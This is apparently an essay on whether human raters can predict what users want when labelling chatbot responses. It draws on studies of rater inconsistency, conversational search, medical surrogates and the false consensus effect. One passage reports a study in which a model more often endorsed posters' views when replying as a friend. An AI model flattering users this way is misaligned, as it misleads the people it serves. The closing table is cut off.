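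The test is very small. With 75 comparisons, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, and the uncertainty is even greater because only ten people took part. The researchers also chose pairs in which the personal details made a substantial difference to the response, and other pairs might be easier or harder to judge consistently.

We can still use the 68% to get a rough idea of how large a gap to expect from inconsistency alone. Suppose that a person has a settled preference between every two responses but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, at random. She will give the same answer twice if she is right both times or wrong both times. The probability of this is

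0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

which happens to be the figure in the test. So an error rate of 20% per answer is enough to explain it.

Now suppose that the former teacher makes errors at this rate whether she answers for herself or for the user. If she thinks the user shares her taste on every pair, her two answers will still differ on 32% of pairs. If she really thinks the user disagrees with her on a quarter of the pairs, her answers will differ on 41%. In general, if she thinks the user disagrees with her on a share d of the pairs, the gap we observe will be

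0.32 + 0.36 × d.

A real difference on 10% of pairs would therefore raise the observed gap from 32% to only about 36%. Researchers would need a few thousand comparisons under each question to detect that increase reliably. CoVal is large enough for this, but a study with ten returning participants is too small.

The calculation also shows how far inconsistency limits accuracy. If users themselves choose "wrongly" 20% of the time, a rater who knew their settled preferences perfectly would match only 80% of their recorded choices. (People can also change their minds for good reasons over three days, in which case some of the 32% isn't error at all.)

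In the beef example, participants reversed six of 73 pairs, or about 8%, which is far below 32%. They gave both rankings in one sitting and could remember the first, while the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had three days to forget, so the lower figure doesn't show that they were unusually consistent or that the two questions are nearly the same. To tell whether 8% is high or low, we would need to know how often people change a personal ranking when they repeat it a few minutes later.

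CoVal doesn't include such a test. In a later study, 685 returning participants ranked responses to prompts they had already seen. But Hitzig and colleagues wanted to test their criteria on new material, so two of the three responses to each prompt were new, and the participants had never ranked the same set before.

The researchers in the memory study dealt with inconsistency by testing their reward model only on pairs where the user had called one response much better. This makes sense for predicting clear preferences, but it would be a poor way to study the gap between O and P. A rater who slightly prefers the gentle review may readily accept that the user wants the blunt one, and dropping slight preferences would remove such cases.

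### Do labels record preferences at all?

The calculation above assumes that people have settled preferences and sometimes make mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is too generous because people often answer without holding a real opinion.

The researchers looked for cases in which the same person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. Their two datasets were PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests were from 0 to 100. They used software to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted a gap of 15 points or more between one person's two scores as an inconsistency. By this standard, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

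They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20%, unless a few very consistent raters supplied most of the pairs or the median leaves out raters who were never inconsistent. The 20% figure seems safer to use.

The 36% for PluriHarms is probably too high. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers themselves considered one request more harmful than the other. A rater who scores the more harmful request 20 points higher is not being inconsistent.

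The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that the two requests in each pair meant the same thing. Here 71% of people's scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the other request in the pair.

In PRISM, the researchers also found 44 cases where someone had scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by what seemed to have gone wrong:

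- In 25 cases, they thought the person had no real preference. Someone had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- In 14 cases, they thought the person had put together a preference on the spot. Someone had given a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
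- In four cases, the person seemed to have misread the task or the response.
- In one case, they thought the person had a real but unsettled opinion.

The researchers chose the 44 cases because the scores already disagreed, so we can't infer from 25 out of 44 how many labels in general record no preference. The sorting also depends heavily on the researchers' own judgement. They report that the inconsistent scores for generic content, such as greetings, all fell into the "no real preference" group, but they had largely defined that group by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

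I think the best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a preference can be real without being steady.

 

Someone who picks the blunt review three times out of four has a weak preference for bluntness. A reward model can learn that preference from enough labels, since the random errors should mostly cancel out.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat preferences that people form on the spot, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. But they reply that averaging doesn't cancel all the errors, because the errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters tended to judge requests less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65, so an average that includes them will be lower, however many labels the developer collects.

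This is a good answer if inconsistency really goes with leniency, but the scale could partly explain the link. A rater who scores nearly every request between 90 and 100 can't score two of them 15 points apart, so she will look consistent whether or not she has thought about them. Someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

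Carelessness could also explain the inconsistencies. If people were just clicking through, a developer could fix the problem with clearer tasks and stricter checks, without any theory of how people form preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and subject of the prompt. So carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though people can pass an attention check and lose interest later.

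Which explanation is right matters a good deal for the comparison between O and P. If the former teacher has a weak but real preference for gentle reviews, asking her repeatedly will reveal it, and researchers can then test whether asking about the user changes her answers. If she has no preference between two reviews, there is no O to compare with P, and any difference between her answers on that pair is meaningless. She might even be more consistent when she answers for the user, because "short and blunt, please" gives her something definite to go on. We can't tell from either of these repeat tests, because both collected only people's own judgements.

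Repeating a question also can't show whether a rater has understood it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who reads "helpful" as "informative" every time will look perfectly consistent, even if the developer meant something else. Similarly, a rater who always answers "which would this user prefer?" according to her own taste would look consistent whenever the question was repeated.

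## How often are raters right about what the person concerned wants?

Repeating a question can't show whether the former teacher is right about the programmer. Someone has to ask the programmer. Because the user has usually gone, many studies instead give the same conversation to several outsiders and check whether they agree with one another, but outsiders can agree and still be badly wrong about what the user wants.

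### Agreement and accuracy

A developer who chooses raters only by how often they agree may choose the less accurate team. Suppose two teams of three raters predict which review programmers would want in each of the same 100 pairs. The raters on the first team, all former teachers, give identical answers and are right on 60 pairs. Each rater on the second team is right on 80, and their mistakes are independent. Any two raters on the second team would agree on only about 68 pairs, but the team's majority verdict would be right on about 90.

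Agreement does put a ceiling on accuracy. When two raters give different answers, at most one of them is right. So if they agree on a share *a* of the items, their average accuracy can be at most

a + (1 − a)/2.

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) gives us only a ceiling on how often raters were right, because it has no answers from real users to compare theirs with. Two raters looked at each of 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the system that "the user would find more satisfying", or said the two were about the same. This is almost exactly the principal-directed question. They gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, so on average they can't have been right about more than 74% of the pairs. If we count only the pairs where both raters picked a winner, they agreed on 65.1% and the ceiling rises to about 83%. They may have been right much less often than either ceiling.

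### Judging other people's searches

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, did have ratings from the users themselves. For 45 days, 51 people at a university brought their own questions to a chat-based search assistant. Other participants played the assistant and looked things up online, because the researchers didn't think existing systems were good enough. After each of the 1,131 usable conversations, the user rated every reply, and then the conversation as a whole, from 0 to 4.

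Nine outsiders, working in groups of three, later read conversations and rated them on the same scale. The researchers told them to put themselves in the user's place as far as they could. The study therefore tests how closely raters match the user's own ratings when they know whose view they are supposed to give.

When all three outsiders gave a conversation the same grade, the user had also given that grade 62% of the time. Many of the mismatches were between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and counting those as one grade raises the figure to 91%. When one outsider disagreed with the other two, the user's grade matched the majority's in 68% of conversations, the dissenter's in 22%, and neither in the rest.

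The 91% is less impressive if most users were satisfied anyway. In the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 people rated 8,060 replies in their own conversations and were satisfied with 6,799 of them. An outsider who answered "satisfied" for every reply would be right 84% of the time.

The large misses are more informative. Chu and colleagues looked at 33 conversations where the user's and the outsiders' ratings differed by at least two points. The user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Eight of these users found the replies too short to be useful, and three found them too long. Others complained of slow replies, an aggressive tone or outdated information, and eight gave no reason. Including two cases where the outsiders thought the replies too short, length accounts for 13 of the 25 gaps with a recorded reason. This is uncomfortably similar to the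 code review. Outsiders who can see how long a reply is still don't know how much patience the user had for it.

The researchers also tried to improve the ratings. When a group disagreed, they first told its members only that they disagreed, then showed them one another's grades, and finally brought them together to discuss the conversations. At each stage we can compare how well the outsiders agreed (using a version of kappa for three raters) with how often they put two conversations in the same order as the user had:

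| Stage | Agreement among outsiders (kappa) | Pairs ordered as the user ordered them |
|---|---|---|
| First grades | −0.13 | 71% |
| Told that they disagreed | 0.18 | 69% |
| Shown one another's grades | 0.40 | 68% |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 71% |

By the end, the outsiders agreed almost perfectly, but they were no better than at the start at telling which conversation the user had liked more. With another way of combining their grades, their accuracy fell from 77% to 72%.

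For single replies, revision raised the share of pairs in the right order from 81% to 84%, with the top two grades merged. The share fell to 72% when a "senior annotator", one of the researchers, settled the remaining disputes.

In absolute terms the outsiders' grades for whole conversations did move slightly towards the users'. After two rounds of revision the average distance had fallen from 0.93 points to 0.89, and exact matches had gone from 33% to 36%. (The 33% is so far below the 62% above that it probably covers only the conversations that outsiders found hardest to settle.)

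An outsider's grades can easily move closer to the user's without the order improving. Suppose the user grades two conversations 3 and 4, and an outsider grades them 2 and 1. After discussion, the outsider changes the grades to 3 and 2. The total distance has halved, from four points to two, but the outsider still grades the first conversation higher, while the user graded the second higher. Chu and colleagues suspect that noise also contributed, because some users supplied many conversations and one badly misjudged conversation then enters many comparisons. If a user supplied 20 conversations, each one makes up 5% of the grades but appears in 19 of the 190 possible pairs, or 10%.

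Reward models used to train chatbots learn from which response raters ranked higher, so a discussion that only raises every grade by a point doesn't change the training data.

### Reading feelings from text

Fewer studies have tested whether outsiders can tell what someone felt, but one has unusually clean data. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 social media users upload 729 of their own posts and tick every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

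Averaged across the emotions, the similar strangers found 29% of what the writers had reported, and 38% of the emotions they named were ones the writers had ticked too. For the dissimilar strangers the figures were 24% and 36%. So being like the writer helped, but not by much. (Language models did somewhat better than both groups.)

This measures accuracy about feelings, not wishes, and choosing among 28 options is much harder than choosing between two code reviews. The posts could also be up to a year old, so some writers may have been reconstructing what they had felt.

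How accurate raters appear also depends on whose answer a study treats as correct. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of 200 text conversations. The crowdworkers agreed poorly with the experts, with a median kappa of 0.20 (in a version that gives partial credit for near misses). But in one set of conversations, the participants themselves had rated how much empathy they perceived. The crowdworkers matched those ratings more closely than the experts did on six of nine qualities, though agreement was still loose, with a median kappa of 0.33. Someone who had only the expert ratings for comparison would have judged the crowdworkers inaccurate and perhaps replaced them with experts, whose ratings were further from the participants' own on most qualities.

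Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) also used trained raters as the standard in *What Users Cannot See*, but for a different purpose. They had GPT-5.6 reply to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. It was more likely to endorse the writer's account of events or moral judgement of other people when it answered as a friend, and more often offered another way of seeing things when it answered as a therapist.

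The researchers then showed 94 American adults one post each, with its three replies. These lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Of 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked, a majority of the lay raters spotted only 18, or 60%.

The lay raters were reading strangers' posts and weren't the users themselves, despite the title. Nobody consulted the people who had written the posts. So the 60% measures agreement between untrained and trained outsiders. Even the two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40.

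The study does show how much a helpfulness rating can leave out. A woman who is furious with her sister may well want to hear that she is right. If so, a rater who picks the friend's reply for her has predicted her wishes correctly, even if a clinician worries that the reply will make the quarrel worse. Her own rating of the reply could settle what she wants now, but not whether the clinician is right to worry.

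### Which qualities outsiders agree about

Agreement among outsiders also depends a lot on what they are judging. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected 1,053 evaluations of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. At least four crowdworkers rated each conversation on 18 qualities, such as accuracy, usefulness and rapport, taking the view of the person looking for a film. The researchers didn't compare these ratings with what the film-seekers thought, so the results only show how far the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

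Some raters were much stricter than others. Until the researchers allowed for this, most of the qualities showed no reliable differences between conversations. Once they had, they estimated that differences between conversations accounted for about 30% of the variation in individual ratings of accuracy or satisfaction, and 12% of the variation in ratings of how human the recommender seemed. The rest came from the raters or from chance.

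Averaging several raters' scores makes them more reliable. With about five raters per conversation, the reliability of the average was 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction, 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness, where 1 would mean no noise from the raters. By the same formula, a developer would need about 16 raters per conversation to judge humanness as reliably as five judge satisfaction. But extra raters won't help if they all misread the film-seeker in the same way.

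Many of the 18 ratings were also correlated. Conversations that raters thought satisfying also got high ratings for trust and for the seeker's intention to use the system again, and ratings of qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness were closely correlated with one another. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which raters seem to form one overall impression and base their individual ratings on it. We should therefore be wary of treating several judgements by one rater about a user as separate pieces of evidence.

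The code review involves both kinds of quality. Outsiders can agree on whether the review found the loop error, but whether its tone would annoy this programmer is closer to rapport.

### Relatives who decide for patients

Medical researchers have tested this kind of prediction for longer and with far more people. When a patient is unconscious or otherwise can't decide about treatment, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate must choose what the patient, who is the principal here, would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgment, and the patient's life can depend on the choice.

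An unconscious patient can't say whether a surrogate has judged their wishes correctly, so researchers use hypothetical scenarios, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) explains. In one scenario, a patient who can still make decisions imagines having been in a coma for months after a stroke, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. A relative separately predicts the patient's answer, and the researchers count how often the two match.

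A systematic review led by David Shalowitz, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), pooled 16 studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin appointed by default, and those who had already discussed the patient's wishes did no better than those who hadn't.

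A figure like 68% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the 2007 article, Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. On the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.) On average, then, the relatives, despite knowing the patient, predicted no better than a rule based on a rough idea of what most Americans want.

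Relatives can do worse than a constant guess. In another study also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and relatives answered questions about hypothetical strokes. Of the patients, 195 wanted a clot-dissolving drug. Relatives predicted 192 of the 200 answers correctly (96%), but answering "yes" for everybody would have scored 97.5%. On whether to join a clinical trial comparing treatments, relatives were right for 148 patients, while answering "no" for everybody would have been right for 157. Raw agreement across the scenarios was 76.5%, but kappa, which allows for such lopsided answers, was never above 0.18.

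Later work has found similar overall accuracy. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed research that included people with dementia or similar conditions and found a median accuracy of 71%. About half of the results lay between 64% and 75%, and the lowest was 33%.

The evidence in their review is mixed on whether talking beforehand helps. In a 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. But in a study of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to be unsure without lowering their odds of being wrong. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, describes the same pattern in earlier research. Talking may turn some "I don't know" answers into predictions that are about as reliable as the rest, which would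 leave families feeling better informed than they are.

A small experiment with 14 pairs suggests that a different kind of preparation might matter more. All the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. With so few people, this could easily be luck, and there were only three kinds of care to choose from. Still, a relative can know someone's values well and predict wrongly because the two of them are picturing different illnesses.

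Some surrogates also aren't trying to make the prediction that researchers score them on. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates about using an algorithm to predict patients' wishes. Five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which relatives were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment, when the scenarios were more extreme, and when they had to choose an answer. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, even relatives who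 mean to follow a partner's wishes can't entirely put their own aside.

### From relatives to raters

A wife may have known her husband for forty years, whereas the former teacher knows the programmer only from one sentence. If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, raters might do even worse.

That doesn't follow, because the questions are different. Most people have never had to decide about a breathing machine, while a rater has probably asked for plenty of recipes, summaries and bug fixes herself. Users also tend to say what they want, and "Short and blunt, please" is a clearer instruction than many families get. The programmer can also look at both reviews before he chooses, whereas a patient has to imagine being in a coma. For requests like his, a rater who reads the prompt carefully could well be right more than 68% of the time.

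The relative's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. If a crude rule about what most Americans want can match close family, then a stranger with a good sense of what most users want might do nearly as well as someone who knows the user, at least where most users want the same thing. Where tastes differ, the stranger has only the prompt to go on. Chu and colleagues' users were sometimes annoyed by short replies and sometimes by long ones, so following the majority's taste would misjudge one group or the other.

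So I don't think the 68% gives us an estimate for chatbots. The 71% to 77% of pairs that outsiders in Chu and colleagues' study initially ordered correctly doesn't give us one either, because they were comparing whole conversations about different questions rather than two answers to the same prompt. But it is still useful to compare raters' accuracy with that of a simple guess. If 80% of users prefer the shorter review, a rater who predicts 78% of their choices correctly does no better than someone who always guesses the shorter one.

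The medical evidence also gives developers some reason to tell raters explicitly whose wishes to follow. Doing so seems to have helped relatives, and it adds only one line to the instructions. But Chu and colleagues' outsiders had that instruction too, and they still missed users' irritation with the length of replies.

### When the principal is unsure or mistaken

All these figures treat the principal's answer as correct. One could object that people don't know what they want well enough for that. A patient might answer the coma question differently next month, and the programmer might prefer the long review if asked later that day.

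Random changes of this kind make raters look worse than they are. Suppose that the principal's recorded answer departs from his settled preference with probability *e*, and that the rater is right about the settled preference with probability *p*. She matches the record when both of them are right about it or both are wrong, so the match rate is

m = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which gives p = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

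The surrogates' measured accuracy is 68%, but their true accuracy depends on how often patients misreport their preferences. It is also 68% if patients never misreport, 72.5% if they misreport 10% of the time, and 80% if they misreport 20% of the time. The 20% rate would account for the results from chatbot users who judged the same pairs again after three days. If patients misreported 32% of the time, the surrogates would be perfectly accurate, and every apparent error would come from the patients' misreporting.

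The same score therefore fits a wide range of abilities, and the only way to narrow it down is to ask the principal twice. Chu and colleagues' data allow a rough check. They tried to predict which of two conversations a user had found more satisfying from ratings of the individual replies. Their simplest method was right 86% of the time with the user's own ratings and 65% of the time with outsiders' ratings. The best method they tried reached 70% with the outsiders' ratings. The 86% is probably too high, because a user who has just marked down a reply may still be annoyed about it when rating the conversation. But the users were consistent enough that their inconsistency can't explain most of the gap.

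Whether a rater appears to be right also depends on how researchers ask users for their views. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people used chatbots, scored them and then answered interview questions about the experience. Their scores were much more lenient than those an automated system assigned from their interview answers, and were only weakly related to the feelings in those answers. A rater could therefore match one measure without matching the other.

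Mistaken answers are harder to deal with, because averaging doesn't remove them. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently rated 150 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. They agreed with each other well, but their ratings of satisfaction, clarity and helpfulness were almost unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task. When the researchers degraded one agent in several ways, the version people liked best was the one cut off halfway through the task. The raters were outsiders, so we can't say that users would have been fooled as well. A real customer would presumably notice that a refund never arrived, but perhaps only after rating the agent.

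The security hole in the programmer's function could cause a similar problem. If he hasn't noticed it and picks the short review that doesn't warn him about it, a rater who predicted that he would want the warning counts as wrong.

A rater could too easily excuse every miss this way. Her claim that he would have agreed with her if he had known better is also a prediction, and it can be wrong for the same reasons. Showing him the hole would test it. If he then wants the warning, she was right about his informed view and wrong only about what he would choose before seeing it. If he still doesn't want the warning because the code will only ever run on his own laptop, she was wrong about both.

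## Why do judgements about others lean towards or away from the judge's own view?

More labels help with raters' random mistakes about users, but not with mistakes that lean in one direction. When the former teacher guesses what the programmer wants, she may lean towards the gentle review because she would like it herself. She may also lean the other way if she decides that programmers are tough and picks a harsher review than he wanted.

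Psychologists noticed decades ago that judgements about others can lean towards the judge's own view. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, mention a 1931 study in which students who admitted to more cheating in exams also expected more cheating from other students. More than a hundred later studies found similar links between what people say about themselves and what they expect of others.

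### The false consensus effect

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave the tendency its usual name. In its best-known experiment, 80 Stanford students who had come for a study of communication were each asked to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They could refuse and still get course credit. Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused, and all then estimated how many others would agree.

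Students who agreed to wear the board guessed, on average, that 62% of people would agree, while those who refused guessed 33%. So each group thought most people would choose as they had. Since 60% did agree, the students who wore the board were nearly right, though this was partly luck. Exactly half agreed to wear the "Repent" board, but those who wore it guessed 64% and those who refused guessed 23%.

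People can show the effect even when they think they are in the minority. In another of the studies, students imagined that a supermarket had secretly filmed them praising it and now wanted permission to use the film in an advertisement. Those who said they would sign the release thought 76% of their peers would sign, while those who said they would refuse thought 57% would. The refusers knew they were in the minority, but they thought that minority was larger than the signers did.

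The effect is stronger for some topics than for others. Ross and colleagues also asked 80 students to describe themselves on 34 points and estimate how many college students were the same. On 32 of the 34, people who put themselves in a category thought it more common than other people did, but many of the differences were tiny. Students who played tennis every week and those who didn't gave similar estimates of how many students play tennis. The gap was larger for some matters of taste. People who preferred brown bread thought 53% of students shared their preference, while people who preferred white bread thought 37% of students preferred brown.

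The basic result seems solid. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 12 classic experiments, chosen partly because other researchers had independently replicated the effects. It is less clear whether the "false" in "false consensus" is justified.

### One's own view is evidence too

The psychologist Robyn Dawes thought that much of the supposed error in judging others by oneself was good reasoning. If most people like gentle reviews, then any particular person probably likes them. Conversely, finding one person who likes gentle reviews is some reason to think that such reviews are popular. Dawes (1999) complained that researchers had called this second inference a "false consensus effect" when the one person was oneself.

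In 1989 he had worked out how large the effect should be, and Krueger and Clement explain the calculation with an urn. The urn holds 100 chips, each blue or red, and every possible mixture is equally likely. Someone draws one chip, and it is blue. An urn with 80 blue chips would produce this result four times as often as an urn with 20, so the first is now four times as probable as the second. The draw also rules out an urn with only red chips. Reweighting every mixture in this way raises the expected share of blue chips from one half to two thirds.

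If someone draws *n* chips and *k* of them are blue, the expected share of blue in a large urn is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The former teacher can treat herself as the first chip. She has no idea how programmers like their reviews, and she assumes that she is as good a sample of them as anyone. Since she likes gentle reviews, she should expect 2/3 of programmers to like them. Another rater who knows equally little but likes blunt reviews should expect only 1/3 to like gentle ones. Their estimates differ by 33 percentage points, although neither has reasoned badly. The gap in the sandwich-board experiment was 29 points.

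The expected share is also the probability that the next programmer picked at random will agree with her, so Dawes's argument applies to guesses about a single user as well as a population.

Suppose the former teacher then asks four programmers, and only one prefers the gentle review. Including her, two of the five people prefer it, so the expected share falls to 3/7, or about 43%. If she had preferred the blunt review, the expected share would be 2/7, or about 29%. Her own taste now changes the estimate by 14 points instead of 33.

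A rater who compares two responses usually has to pick one, which makes her seem to rely on her own taste more than she does. If she thinks the probability that the user wants the gentle review is 2/3, she will pick the gentle review, and if she thinks it is 3/7, she will pick the blunt one. If her own taste is all she ever knows about users, her best guess will match her own preference on every pair, even though she is far from certain about any of them. So a rater whose own-view and principal-directed judgements are identical may be incapable of imagining another point of view, or she may just have had no other evidence.

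Dawes's numbers depend on two generous assumptions. One is that every share is equally likely beforehand. But most raters have met enough people to know roughly how many enjoy blunt criticism, and the more they know, the less their own taste should matter. The other is that the rater resembles a random member of the group she is judging. If a former teacher is judging a programmer, and teachers and programmers have very different tastes, her own preference may be almost no evidence of his.

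### Do people give themselves too much weight?

Krueger and Clement agreed that some projection is reasonable, and tested whether people do too much of it. In one experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant by chance, who said he had agreed, and estimated again. They gave further estimates after hearing about 3 and then 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. The students also said whether they would have worn the sign themselves.

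By Dawes's formula, a student's own answer should matter less and less. If she knows the answers of *m* other people, then switching her own answer should move her estimate by 1/(m + 3). This can be compared with the actual gap between the estimates of students who would have agreed and students who wouldn't:

| Other people known to have agreed | Gap the formula allows | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
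| 0 | 33 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 17 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 15 points |

With little other information, the students gave their own answers no more weight than the formula allows. But they hardly reduced that weight when they learned more. (Krueger and Clement found no reliable change in the gap.) After hearing about 20 people who had all agreed to wear the sign, the students should have estimated over 90%. Those who would have worn it themselves estimated 67%, and the others estimated 52%.

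Krueger and Clement concluded that people weren't reasoning statistically even when their answers fitted the formula. They thought people automatically assume others are like them, and that this assumption happens to give sensible results when there is no other evidence.

One could object that the students had only ignored the 20 people, and hadn't especially favoured themselves. When 97 other students imagined drawing 20 blue chips in a row from an urn, they made the same mistake, putting the share of blue at 84% instead of 95%. A student might also have had reason to discount the 20 people, doubting that 20 people met by pure chance would all agree.

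Another of the experiments answers part of this objection, because it compares a person's own answer with exactly one other. Each of 97 students said whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would agree. A computer then showed them the answer of one other student, supposedly picked at random. If students treated the two answers as equally informative, those who agreed and saw a stranger disagree would give the same estimate as those who disagreed and saw a stranger agree. The first group estimated 59% and the second 47%, and a student's own answer had more than twice as much influence as the stranger's.

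The students knew that other people project their own views onto others. When asked to guess the stranger's estimate, they expected a higher figure if the stranger agreed with the statement, and the difference was about as large as the one between their own estimates. But knowing this didn't lead them to correct themselves.

Telling people about the problem didn't help much either. In the remaining experiment, 122 students responded to 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated how many people agreed with each. For all 40 statements, students who agreed gave higher estimates than students who disagreed. The researchers warned one group about this tendency, showed another the correct percentage after every estimate, did both for a third group and neither for a fourth. The average gap between the estimates of students who agreed and those who disagreed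 was 13 percentage points in the group that got neither and 9 in the group that got both, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance.

Projection was still useful. The students' estimates correlated only weakly with the true percentages (0.07), and this correlation almost vanished when the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers. Without projecting, the students would have had almost no idea which statements were popular. But they couldn't tell when to project. Students whose answers were typical of the population should have projected more than students with unusual answers, but both groups projected equally.

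Raters' tendency to project their own tastes onto users is a worry for developers who use a small team of raters. A rater with ordinary tastes can do this and still usually be right about users, but one with unusual tastes will be wrong more often and is apparently no more cautious.

### A formula for the pull

A simple formula describes the pull towards one's own view. Let E be what the evidence about the other person suggests, such as the wording of his request. Let *w* be the weight that the rater gives to her own view, from 0 to 1. Then

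P = wO + (1 − w)E.

Suppose that the former teacher and the programmer each have a favourite level of gentleness between 0 and 10. Hers is 8. "Short and blunt, please" suggests that his is 3. If she gives her own taste a weight of 0.4, her prediction is

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.

She has moved most of the way from her own taste to his, but not far enough. If his favourite level is 3, she has overestimated it by two points.

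A small error of this kind can reverse a preference label. Suppose the blunt review scores 2 for gentleness and the gentle one scores 7. A programmer who wants a 3 is much closer to the blunt review. But the former teacher thinks he wants a 5, which is closer to 7, so she picks the gentle one. With a weight of 0.2, she would have predicted 4 and picked the blunt review. The label for this pair changes from right to wrong when the weight rises above 0.3.

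Dawes's argument fits the same formula, with a weight that shrinks as evidence grows. For someone who knows the answers of *m* other people, the right value of *w* is 1/(m + 3). In the example with four programmers, the estimate from their answers alone is that 1/3 of programmers like gentle reviews, and the former teacher's own taste gets a weight of 1/7. Her prediction is then 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/3, which is 3/7 as before. So a positive weight isn't a mistake in itself, but it is a mistake to keep a weight of 0.4 after reading a request in which the user says plainly what they want.

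We can't work out from a single prediction how much weight a rater gives her own taste. If her own favourite is 8 and she predicts 5, she may have read the request correctly as a 3 and given her taste a weight of 0.4, misread it as a 4 and used a weight of 0.25, or misread it as a 5 and given her taste no weight. To separate these possibilities, researchers need several raters with different tastes to judge the same request. If a second rater's favourite is 3 and she also predicts 3, a five-point difference in taste has produced a two-point difference in prediction, which implies a weight of 0.4.

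This only works if both raters read the request in the same way. Someone who likes gentle reviews may have mostly gentle friends, and so may have good reason to think gentleness is popular. Her prediction would then match her taste even if she gave that taste no weight.

### Predicting other people and an AI

Recent experiments have measured the pull in roughly this way. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) recruited 300 Americans online in January 2025 and gave them nine economic decisions. Some were gambles, and others involved choosing how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants first made each choice for themselves, for small sums of real money. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, when the researchers told it to decide on behalf of a busy human user. Each prediction within 10% of the right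 answer earned ten cents.

In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new people, who predicted the other participants' average choice instead of the chatbot's.

For each decision, He and colleagues calculated how much predictions rose when people's own choices rose by one token. This coefficient, which corresponds to the weight *w* in the formula, was positive for every decision. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 for predictions about the chatbot and from 0.22 to 0.59 for predictions about people. These figures are probably a little low, because careless or hasty choices poorly reflect what someone wants. When the researchers corrected for this in the six decisions where they could, the coefficients rose to 0.41–0.55 for the chatbot and 0.40–0.69 for people.

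The gift of 100 tokens shows what such coefficients mean. The last two rows give the predictions that the fitted relationship implies for a person who gives nothing and for a person who gives half:

| Tokens given, out of 100 | Predicting other people | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own average gift | 20 | 27 |
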